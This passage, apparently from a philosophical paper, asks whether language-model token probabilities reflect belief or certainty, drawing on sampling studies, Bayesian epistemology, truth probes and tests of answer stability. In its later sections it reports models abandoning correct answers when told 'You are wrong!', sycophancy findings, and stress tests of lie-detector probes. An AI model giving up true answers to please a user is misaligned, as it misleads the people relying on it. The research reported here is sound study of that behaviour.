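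Language models often don't put most of their probability on the likelier answer. When a problem listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers tested, even though white was more common in half of those pairs and purple was therefore the worse guess. When white came first, the model tended to choose whichever colour was more common. Part of the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those in the problem is therefore an error caused by the words and their order, and can't be explained by the model choosing the best answer.

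Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, used ten familiar chance scenarios and told the models to reply with only the result. They tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, drew five responses to each prompt, and then repeated the test with prompts that specified a "fair" coin or a choice "uniformly at random". Every response was a possible outcome, but the probabilities were far from the odds:

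| Scenario, with fairness specified | True probability of each outcome | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Roll of a die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The numbers for the models are the average probabilities of the responses they gave. Both models said "heads" every time and rolled a 4 every time. Asking for a random choice sometimes helped, as with Shakespeare's plays, where DeepSeek-Chat's figure had been 0.979, but it made things worse for playing cards, raising its figure from 0.6 to 0.994. Five responses per prompt is a small sample, and the companies' software shows only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, so the smaller differences may not mean much, though these limitations hardly affect the coin result.

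It is also the clearest case against reading a token probability as a probability of truth. No coin was flipped, so there was no result for the model to be 99.9% sure of. Since heads and tails are equally good guesses, the model loses no accuracy by always saying "heads".

Several experiments show that missing information about the odds doesn't explain these probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%.

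They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 when GPT-4o had to choose and 0.03 when it had to describe. Raising the temperature couldn't have fixed the larger error. On some tasks the top logit led the next by more than 14, and turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

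This pattern is what one would expect from a system that looks for the best single answer. Yang and Zhang (2025) found an even sharper version of it in *Failure to Mix*. They asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and varied that probability from 0 to 100%. All eight nearly always answered "0" when it was below 50% and "1" when it was above. In a more realistic problem, a model had to assign an ambiguous fragment of genetic material to one of two genes so that the overall results would reflect the genes' true activity. All five models tested correctly calculated that they should choose gene A 40% of the time, but they almost never chose it.

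Here, unlike in Tommy's case, the behaviour is a failure even on Wagner and Abend's account of what models are for. The user has asked for a random choice, and always giving the more likely answer doesn't provide one. The models seem to treat these requests like questions with one correct answer, for which that behaviour is right.

That habit doesn't explain everything either. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave heads a probability of 0.678 when told that a coin had a 0.5% chance of landing heads. This is wrong both as an event probability and as a best guess, and it probably reflects the general preference for "heads" that other researchers have found in language models. Arabi and colleagues then rewarded the model for outcomes it produced too rarely and penalised it for those it produced too often. After about an hour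 of training on one processor, the probability of heads had fallen to 0.041. Training also reduced the average error on types of distribution that were not in the training data, but only by about a third.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Post-training seems to cause much of the concentration on one answer. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage of its training. Its average error in sampling was 0.236 after pretraining and rose at each later stage, to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. To check whether more training alone explained the rise, they looked at a version of Qwen2.5 that its developers had trained further on code. Its error was 0.168, slightly lower than the pretrained model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.540. Still, all three pretrained models that Jang and colleagues compared with tuned versions failed on the harder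 tasks.

The answer that a tuned model settles on may have little to do with the text it first learned from. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared how pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of several models choose a number. Tuning concentrated the probabilities in every pair, sometimes until the model always chose the same number, but the pretrained version's preferences did not predict which number the tuned version would settle on. If a finished chatbot gives 42 a probability of 0.9 when a user asks for a random number, that doesn't mean 42 is the right answer or that 90% of writers would have chosen it. For such a model, the "probability of text" in premise 2 is the probability that this system will produce the text, and what we can infer from it about human writing depends on how the developers trained the system.

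### When token probabilities do track truth

A token's probability can be close to the probability that an answer is correct under the right conditions. The standard example, which Ahdritz and colleagues mention, is that pretrained models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

Two features of these questions allow a token's probability to match the probability that the answer is correct. First, the answer is a single letter, so the model doesn't have to divide its probability among different wordings. When a question has many correct answers, such as a request to name a prime, the model can be right while giving each one only 2%. Second, exam questions usually appear in text with correct answers, so predicting the text is nearly the same as predicting the truth. Where the text is inaccurate, the model can give a high probability to a myth. Even if the two probabilities match at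 first, post-training can make them differ by moving probability towards the best answer.

So premise 2 is right that pretraining fits a model to text, and that the probability of text tracks truth only to the extent that the text itself does and the question fixes the form of the answer. This is a good reason not to treat a token probability as the model's credence in a claim. For the same reason, critics can't treat a token probability of 0.98 for "Paris" as a 2% doubt that Paris is the capital of France.

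The word "only" makes the stronger claim in premise 2, and the tests against known odds are some evidence against it. GPT-4o gave almost all of its probability to the answer A, but when asked, it could still report that A should come up 70% of the time. It therefore had information about the odds beyond its probability for A. A critic can reply that "70%" is also just a likely piece of text. The same reply applies to anything else a model writes, so evidence that could settle the matter would have to come from what the network computes before it writes.

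## Does certainty require probability 1 in people or ideal reasoners?

Premise 4 is that knowing a settled fact takes certainty, which comes from observation or proof. Language models supposedly fail to meet this standard. If certainty means a credence (degree of belief) of exactly 1, then observation must be able to raise a credence to 1. Bayesian epistemology, a leading theory of how credences should respond to evidence, implies that observation can't do this for most claims about the world.

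### Twelve observations

This is easiest to see with odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9 to 1. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to a million, and each of twelve independent observations favours it ten to one.

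| Observations so far | Odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 12 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.999999 |

The claim seemed absurd at first and is now about as safe as anything in daily life, but a doubt of one in a million remains. Twelve more observations would reduce that doubt to one in a billion billion. No finite number of observations would remove it, much as no finite gap between logits makes a softmax probability equal 1.

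This result depends on the observers being independent. If eleven of them had copied the first, their reports would add nothing, and the odds of the claim would still be 1 to 100,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, uses this arithmetic in Read the Sequences' *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* to propose excluding 0 and 1 from the probabilities, just as mathematicians exclude infinity from the integers. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the distance between two credences is the amount of evidence needed to get from one to the other. Going from 0.502 to 0.503 takes almost none. Going from 0.9999 to 0.99999 is a smaller change in probability, but it takes evidence that favors the claim by about ten to one. Getting to 0 or 1 would take an infinite amount of evidence.

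### The case for never reaching 1

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving nothing a prior probability of zero unless it is logically impossible, and he named this Cromwell's rule. Cook (2008), in *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, traces the name to Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Cook's example is a drunk who claims to predict coin flips. A run of correct predictions will raise the confidence of someone who thinks the claim very unlikely, but not of someone who gives it a probability of 0, because 0 times any likelihood ratio is still 0.

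Evidence likewise can't change a credence of 1. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* applies the rule to every claim about the observable world, because a reasoner who wasn't infinitely certain of a fact before making any observations won't become so after finitely many.

Philosophers call a general version of the rule *regularity*. It requires a credence above 0 in any claim that could be true, and therefore a credence below 1 in any claim that could be false. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* discusses three reasons for accepting it. The first is that credence should match the strength of the evidence, and the evidence for a claim that could be false can always be challenged. The second is open-mindedness, since a credence of 1 amounts to a decision never to reconsider. The third is that someone with a credence of 1 in a claim should be willing to accept a bet that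 pays nothing if the claim is true and costs them everything they own if it is false.

If regularity is right, an ideal reasoner would not have a credence of 1 that Paris is the capital of France. Critics could then hardly fault a model for giving that answer a probability below 1.

### Exceptions and objections

Regularity can't cover everything, because probability theory requires some probabilities to be 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, the probabilities of all the possibilities must sum to 1, and a logical truth holds in every possibility, so its probability is 1. Yudkowsky accepts that dropping 1 would mean deriving some standard theorems again, but points out that even a die isn't infinitely certain to show a number from 1 to 6, because it might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor. That is a fair point about the die, but it doesn't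 apply to "either the die shows a six or it doesn't", which is true even if the die lands on its edge or is hit by a meteor.

An ideal reasoner can have a credence of 1 that 2 + 2 = 4. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, it is necessarily true, and an ideal reasoner gives it a probability of 1, but a real person who has never seen a proof still has good reason to hesitate.

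There are also exceptions outside logic and mathematics. It seems reasonable to have a credence of 1 that you exist, or that you are experiencing blackness while you are experiencing it. Tang also discusses an infinitely fine dart that lands at random on a dartboard. The board has so many points that the probability of hitting any particular one is 0, and the probability of missing it is 1. Yet the dart has to hit some point. Some defenders of regularity reply that the true probability of hitting a particular point is infinitesimal, greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. This reply is controversial, and if it fails, a probability of 1 doesn't even guarantee that a claim is true.

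Conditionalization, the standard Bayesian way to update, creates a more everyday difficulty. It rules out every possibility that conflicts with the evidence and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which gives the evidence itself a probability of 1. The calculation in the table above did this twelve times. The claim never reached certainty, but the calculation assumed that each observation had happened as reported. If one of the observers later admits to misreading the instrument, ordinary conditionalization cannot lower the probability of that observation.

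The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that avoids this. Suppose someone glances at a smudged atlas and becomes 95% confident that the label beside Australia's capital reads "Canberra". If it does, they would be 99.9% confident that Canberra is the capital, and if it doesn't, only 20% confident. Jeffrey's rule averages the two:

0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.96.

Neither the label nor the capital gets a probability of 1. However, the rule takes the 95% as given and doesn't determine how confident someone should be after glancing at a smudged label.

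Timothy Williamson, by contrast, allows a probability of 1 for many ordinary facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008), he holds that a person's evidence is everything they know. Any fact a person knows is therefore part of their evidence, so its probability on that evidence is 1. If Ana knows that Paris is the capital of France, the claim has probability 1 for her, even if she would be nervous about betting her house on it.

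Williamson's view gives premise 4 less support than it seems to, because his probability of 1 isn't permanent. New evidence can destroy knowledge, and then the probability drops. The probability of 1 is also a consequence of knowing something, so it can't be a condition that a person has to meet first. If a model could know that Paris is the capital of France, that fact would have an evidential probability of 1 for the model too, whatever probability softmax assigned to the token. If the model couldn't know it, the reason would have to be something other than the token's probability.

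### Knowing with some doubt left over

Most everyday knowledge seems compatible with a small chance of error. *Fallibilism* is the view that a person can know something even though their reasons for believing it don't guarantee that it is true, so its probability given those reasons can be below 1. Tang's example is the claim that no asteroid collided with Earth in 400 BCE. People may well know this, but Tang suggests that a credence of 1 in it might be hubris.

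Fallibilists usually treat certainty as more demanding than knowledge. They can accept that nobody is absolutely certain about the asteroid and still reject premise 4, because they think a person can know a settled fact without being absolutely certain of it.

Philosophers have not settled how demanding certainty is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* compares theories by which of six claims they count as certain. The claims range from "It will rain in Paris in exactly one month at 5 p.m." to "All bachelors are unmarried men". One in between is "My car is in the parking lot", said by someone who parked it there five minutes ago. The strictest theories count none of the six as certain. Other strict theories count only the claim about bachelors, or that claim and one about a pain the person is feeling now. More moderate theories also count the claim about the car.

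The strict theories have a serious argument in their favor. Someone offered a bet in which their family will be tortured if a claim is false may reasonably refuse, even if the claim is that bachelors are unmarried. But strict theories fit badly with how people use the word "certain". Suppose a man has lost his wallet and his wife suggests that it might be in a restaurant. He replies that this is impossible, because he didn't go to the restaurant. If certainty requires a probability of 1, his reply is false, and it would be true to say that the wallet might be on the Moon.

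Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that doubting one thing means relying on others. A person who wonders whether an atlas is out of date takes for granted that countries exist and that printed words keep their meanings overnight. Wittgenstein compared such claims to hinges, which must stay fixed for a door to turn. On this account, a claim is certain because of its role in a person's thinking, not because it has a particular probability.

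The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on certainty objects that this seems to be only psychological certainty, since people may be unable to question a hinge claim that is false. Similarly, Moon's *Certainty* gives the example of Fred, who can be certain that all vaccines are dangerous without any good evidence. Wittgenstein's hinges therefore help explain what it is to treat a claim as settled, but they don't show that anyone is entitled to do so.

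### Belief above a threshold

A simpler proposal is that believing something just means having a high enough credence in it. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* examines the matching claim about rationality, that it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to be sufficiently confident in it. If the threshold were 0.99, a person with a credence of 0.999 that Paris is the capital of France would believe it.

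The lottery paradox is the best-known objection. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999. This is above the threshold, so it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If it is also rational to combine beliefs, it is rational to believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose, which contradicts the known fact that one will win.

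One way out is to deny that it's always rational to combine rational beliefs, because small risks of error add up. In Silva's example, twelve independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, so the probability that all twelve are true is only about 0.28. But many philosophers think that even the outright belief that ticket 1 will lose isn't rational, however large the lottery, because the evidence is merely statistical.

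This gives critics of language models a better argument than premise 3 does. If a model's only ground for answering "Paris" is that the word usually comes next, it is in a position like that of someone holding a lottery ticket, and raising the probability wouldn't help it any more than a bigger lottery would help the ticket holder.

But the comparison fails because the odds against a ticket are the same whether or not it is the winner, while text about France depends on the facts. People write that Paris is the capital because it is, and if the government had moved to Lyon, they would write that instead. Philosophers call a belief *sensitive* when the person wouldn't hold it if it were false. Some of the moderate theories in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explain certainty through this kind of link between belief and fact. A model's answer about France could have that link, but a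 belief about a lottery ticket can't.

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps the threshold and tries to avoid the paradox. According to Silva, it aims to do so without giving up probabilities, consistency or the rule that beliefs combine. Roughly, a person believes a claim only if its probability stays above the threshold under every supposition compatible with what they believe. The claim that ticket 1 will lose has a probability of 0.999, but this falls to exactly one half if we suppose that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. With a threshold of one half, the claim isn't stable, so it doesn't count as a belief.

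Suppose someone has a credence of 0.98 that Paris is the capital of France and divides the other 0.02 among other French cities. If those are the only possibilities under consideration, supposing anything that doesn't rule out Paris leaves its probability at 0.98 or raises it. So a credence of 0.98 is enough for the person to believe that Paris is the capital, even though 0.999 isn't enough to believe that the ticket will lose.

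The theory has a cost, which appears when the person thinks about France and the lottery together. Consider the supposition that either Paris is the capital and ticket 1 wins, or Paris isn't the capital. Given this, the probability of Paris is

0.00098 / (0.00098 + 0.02) ≈ 0.05,

and the belief is no longer stable. If the original doubt about Paris had been one in a million, the result would have been about 0.999, and the belief would have survived. Leitgeb accepts that what a person can rationally believe depends partly on which possibilities they are distinguishing. Even so, the theory never requires a credence of 1. It requires the remaining doubt to be small compared with the possibilities in play.

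### What empirical certainty amounts to

Premise 4 could also mean that knowing a settled fact takes empirical certainty. This much more reasonable standard has long been called "moral certainty". In the Latin version of the *Principles of Philosophy*, Descartes described it as certainty sufficient for ordinary life, even if the claim is uncertain in relation to the absolute power of God. The French version adds that people never normally doubt such things, though they know that what they believe may, absolutely speaking, be false. In his example there, people who have never been to Rome don't doubt that it is a town in Italy, although everyone who told them so could have been deceiving them.

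This kind of certainty is open to revision, so a Bayesian would put the credence of someone who has it a little below 1. A probability below 1 therefore can't distinguish models from people.

Proof doesn't restore the contrast either, because the person checking a proof may miss a mistake. Descartes drew a related distinction between being certain of a mathematical truth while attending to it clearly and being safe from doubt about it later. He thought an atheist mathematician could have the first kind of certainty but not the second. Most people who rely on a theorem are in a weaker position than that mathematician, since they have never gone through the proof.

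Models might differ from people in where their support comes from. Lisikh's two sources, observation and deduction, leave out *testimony*, the philosophical term for learning something from another person's word. Descartes's example of Rome relies on testimony, and in ordinary speech testimony can support certainty. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter says it is certain that John isn't sick, "because the doctor told me so".

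It is hard to learn which city is a country's capital without testimony. Someone standing in the middle of Paris can see buildings and traffic, but has to rely on a law, an official or a sign to know that the city is the capital.

### Does a model learn by testimony?

A good case for saying yes starts from how the information reaches the model. Officials, geographers and residents wrote down what they knew about France, and training on their text changed the model's parameters. A child who learns the same fact from an atlas is at the end of a similar chain. Neither needs to be the intended reader, since historians learn a great deal from private diaries. The model can't identify which passage taught it about Paris, but that isn't a decisive objection, because most adults know that Brussels is a capital without remembering who told them.

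The case against is that testimony involves more than exposure to words. A hearer normally understands that a speaker is claiming something and accepts it on the speaker's word. On some theories, the speaker also gives a kind of promise that the claim is true, and the hearer can complain if it isn't. Nothing in the pretraining loss corresponds to any of this, because the loss is computed the same way for a novel and an encyclopedia.

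A defender can reply that predicting text well requires treating novels and encyclopedias differently, so training may teach a model to distinguish them even though the loss has no term for the difference. This is plausible, but distinguishing two kinds of writing is different from believing one of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do anything like believing.

Even if the critics are right that training isn't testimony, the model's answers could still have support. Tree rings aren't testimony either, but they are good evidence of past rainfall because rainfall affects how trees grow. Text can be evidence about France in the same way. Premise 4 would still need an argument that this kind of support is always too weak.

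A more substantial difference is that people can check some reports against the world. For example, a person can visit a few of the places in an atlas and find them where the map puts them. A learner that has only text can compare texts only with other texts. This is a problem on David Hume's view, which holds that people are justified in trusting what others say because experience has shown them that such reports are usually true. Thomas Reid held that people may trust others by default unless they have a reason not to. On his view, a learner that has only text might be entitled to start by trusting it.

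That advantage is real but limited, because people check only a tiny fraction of what they learn from others. A visitor who sees that Paris is on the Seine has confirmed its location, but not that it is the capital. For most settled questions, people rely on agreement among many sources, as a text-trained model does.

Agreement among sources is strong evidence only to the extent that the sources are independent. In the example of the twelve observations, eleven copies of one report added nothing to the odds, but during pretraining every repetition in the text affects what a model learns. Developers remove many duplicates from training text, but a myth that thousands of people have put into their own words is harder to filter out. People can also be misled by hearing the same rumour from ten friends, though they can ask the friends where they heard it. A model can't do this during pretraining,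 so it can learn about a claim's origin only from whatever signs the text contains.

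## Do models treat some claims as settled?

A model treats a claim as settled when it relies on the claim without checking it again. A token probability can't show whether a model does this, so researchers have looked for evidence inside the network, in the model's decisions, and in its replies when someone tells it that it is wrong.

Researchers who try to measure a model's confidence often describe the result as the model's credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether researchers mean this literally, whether models have credences, and whether current methods detect them.

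Keeling and Street think researchers mean it literally when they say a model is confident. A researcher who calls a model 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is talking about a film, so the phrase can't just be shorthand for the probability of the next token. Keeling and Street also reject reading it as shorthand for a useful number that engineers extract from the model, whatever the model believes, because many of these researchers want honest models and worry that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real credence that the numbers might not match.

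Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. They are more doubtful about the methods for measuring credences. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is, ask whether a claim is true and measure the probability the model assigns to "True", or ask the same question many times and count the answers. With the last method, if 95 of 100 replies name Fincher, the model's credence in that answer is supposed to be about 95%.

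Estimating a model's credence by counting its answers can go badly wrong. Toney-Wails and Wails got an unbroken run of "heads" from GPT-4.1, and counting would turn that into a credence of 1. Keeling and Street conclude that models might have credences even if most published claims about those credences are false.

### Looking for truth inside the network

Probing examines a model's internal computations instead of the text it writes. When a model reads a sentence, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes only these numbers as input. Researchers train it on statements they know to be true or false until it can tell them apart. If the probe also works on subjects it wasn't trained on, the activations probably contain something that correlates with truth.

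Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported good results with early probes of this kind. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt them for Meta's LLaMA 30B and then tried a very simple change, which was to put "not" in the statements. These are the results for the network's last layer, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Statements tested | Science facts | Company facts |
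|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated statements, with no negated sets in training | 40.8% | 55.5% |
| Negated statements, after training on negations from the other subject | 52.6% | 56.7% |

A probe that ignored "not" would classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true, and its accuracy would drop from 82.6% to about 17% on negated statements. The actual accuracy was 40.8%, which is higher than that but still worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that matches truth in the training statements. That feature could be how often the words appear together, which Lisikh thinks is the only information a model has.

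They don't conclude that models lack beliefs, though. A system can track the truth as a means to another end, just as a student who cares only about marks still has a reason to learn the right answers. Knowing what is true could help a model predict text, but whether training produces this knowledge is an empirical question.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) attributes some of the trouble to the design of the probes. Most probes had to label every statement true or false, even if the model had no information about it. Their training labels came from what people know, but a model may not have learned the same facts, such as where Bissau is. They also usually read the activations only at the last token, so they could miss a signal that appeared earlier in the sentence.

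Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe reads every token and classifies statements as true, false or neither. They count a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned supports it above some threshold, false if what the model has learned supports its negation above a threshold, and neither if both fall short. This is close to the Lockean account of belief, with room for having no opinion. They made up names to get statements that no model could have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

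The researchers tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The older probes often labelled the made-up statements true or false with high confidence. The new probe did better and carried over better from one subject to another. To check whether the signal affected the model's output, they shifted the activations along the direction the probe had learned for "true". This changed the probability of a sentence's correct ending more than that of a random ending, and the effect was nearly three times as large as with the simplest of the older probes.

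This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. It is weaker evidence that models represent their own ignorance, because the "neither" class may partly reflect unfamiliar words such as "Staakess". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that using made-up statements as a stand-in for missing knowledge needs further validation.

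In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested no longer flagged falsehoods reliably. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared several kinds of lie detector and concluded that they "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". So there is decent evidence that networks encode something related to truth, but no probe can yet confirm that a particular model believes Paris is the capital of France.

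### Sixteen questions and one degree of belief

People's beliefs also show in what they do. If Ana thinks it will probably rain, she takes an umbrella and turns down a bet on sunshine. A single guess about how strongly she believes it will rain predicts both choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether the same is true of language models.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read about a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. In the scientific domain, it read about two conditions in a social science experiment and had to predict which would produce the higher result.

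The model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. It gave a numerical probability in one, a rough judgment on a five-step scale in two, and a decision in the other 13. One of the 13 was a plain decision, such as whether to test the patient. The other 12 presented four trade-offs in three ways each. For example, one trade-off appeared as an instruction to act if the probability was above 20%, as a rule that a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Someone trying to get the best average result should act above 20% in all three.

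Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For the decisions, their formula amounts to

odds of acting = (odds on the event ÷ odds at the threshold)^β,

where the odds on the event come from z, and β controls how sharply the model's behaviour changes at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20%. If β is 1, a model with a degree of belief of 10% acts 31% of the time, and one with 30% acts 63% of the time. If β is 10, these figures become 0.03% and 99.5%, which is close to a simple rule of acting above 20% and not below it.

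To test the idea, the researchers estimated z for new cases from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. They measured concordance, which is how often the predictions put responses in the right order (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models in all three domains, and much lower for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference.

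For the most capable models, the predictions also held up when the researchers fitted the formula on two domains and tested it on the third, or did the same with the three ways of presenting a trade-off. This makes it less likely that z is just a convenient summary of one set of answers. The model's stated probability was also a good guide to z, and alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other answers together.

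Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher degree of belief before acting when the prompt presented the decision as a bet. These effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail.

The stronger models' decisions also came closer to a sharp threshold, and acting on a threshold is one way to treat something as settled. A doctor who tests every patient with at least a 20% chance of kidney disease orders the same test at 60% as at 90%, so the remaining doubt doesn't affect the decision. Yang and Zhang found a similar step in models asked for random answers. It was a fault there, but it makes sense for a model that is choosing what to do.

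The doctor has settled only whether to test, not whether the patient is ill. A claim is settled in a stronger sense if someone's credence in it is above every threshold that is likely to come up. A credence of 0.98 that Paris is the capital of France is above the threshold unless the harm of being wrong is more than 49 times the benefit of being right.

Smolin and Wilder didn't test settled claims. In all three of their domains, the model had to judge from incomplete information. It would be a little surprising if a model that made firm choices about a suspected werewolf was less firm about the capital of France, but that extrapolates from their results.

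Smolin and Wilder also found that a degree of belief can depend on the conversation as well as on the model. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

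### "Are you sure?"

If stability is part of belief, as Leitgeb's theory holds, another test is to challenge a correct answer and see if it survives. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, did this with 200 mathematics and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a set designed to avoid overlap with training data. Every question had one correct answer. After the model answered, they asked "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run from the same first answer, told it "You are wrong!" They gave no reasons and no new information. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were correct:

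| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Gemini 3 Pro seems to treat its correct answers as settled. When asked "Are you sure?", it gave up only two of them and corrected seven mistakes. GPT-5.2 gave up 72 of its correct answers, more than half, and corrected six mistakes.

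The last column makes it hard to conclude that GPT-5.2 barely believed its answers. A flat contradiction should shake a weak belief at least as much as a mild question does, but GPT-5.2 gave up only 30 correct answers when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, giving up nine after the question and 93 after the contradiction. The two models started with nearly the same accuracy. They seem to have learned to respond differently to different phrases, which isn't what a single underlying strength of belief would produce.

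Other studies also find that wording matters a great deal. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested small models with 12 different pressure scripts. Depending on the script, the share of known answers that one Qwen model abandoned ranged from 22 percentage points lower than under a standard script to 8 points higher. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested frontier models on short moral stories. They found almost no relationship between how far a model moved when a user stated the opposite opinion and how far it moved when a user merely disputed its answer.

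How a model responds to a challenge also depends on how much it can write. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the length allowed for the reply before they answered again. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers on a general knowledge test. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A model that seems to give in to pressure may therefore sometimes lack the room to check its work.

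Lee also gives a simple rule for when a challenge helps. If a model is right on a fraction a of the questions, corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers and gives up a fraction k of its right ones, the change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − ak.

For Qwen3-4B with the longer replies, the net gain in accuracy is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057. But if a model is already right 98% of the time, as it might be on capital cities, a challenge helps only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than 49 times the rate at which it gives up right ones. Asking "Are you sure?" about easy facts will therefore usually lower accuracy.

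### A document that contradicts a known fact

Saadat and Nemzer's models had to work out their answers, whereas a model can remember a fact like the capital of France from training. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested 200 such facts in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, half about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views in a larger collection and half about those with the fewest. Eight models saw a document that gave a wrong answer. In one exchange about who directed an obscure film, the correct name, Gus Trikonis, was already in the transcript when the user cited a source that named David Nutter.

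Earlier work by Jeripity Venkata found that models tend to keep their answers about famous subjects and follow the document about obscure ones, which is roughly what one would expect if models held some facts more firmly than others. Because fame is only a rough guide to what a model knows, the new study also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On the obscure facts, models gave an average rating of 4.42 when they kept to the correct answer and 2.98 when they followed the document.

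Among the obscure facts, models gave higher confidence ratings to those they had answered correctly before seeing any document, although this accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The models' written reasoning was less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer who had discovered a famous comet and also taught guitar. In one reply it then partly accepted a document that called Seki a politician, and in the other it rejected the document, but it rated its confidence at 4 both times.

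The instructions for these two replies differed, with the second prompt telling the model to rely on its own knowledge. When a prompt told the models to answer only from the document, they did so about 98% of the time. This isn't evidence of weak belief, since a person can also report what a document says without believing it. A changed answer is therefore evidence about belief only if the model took the question to be about the world rather than the document.

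### Weak belief or deference?

A model might change its answer when challenged because it was never sure, because it gives too much weight to what others say, or because it is trying to please the user. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separates the first two explanations by measuring confidence before the challenge. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received contrary advice, supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy. For this part of the study, the researchers hid Gemma's first answer from it.

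An ideal reasoner updates as in the example of the twelve observations. If advice that is right 70% of the time supports the other option, it favours that option by 7 to 3, so the reasoner should switch only if its confidence in its original answer was below 70%. Advice that is right half the time carries no information and should never change the answer.

| Accuracy of the advice | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
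|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

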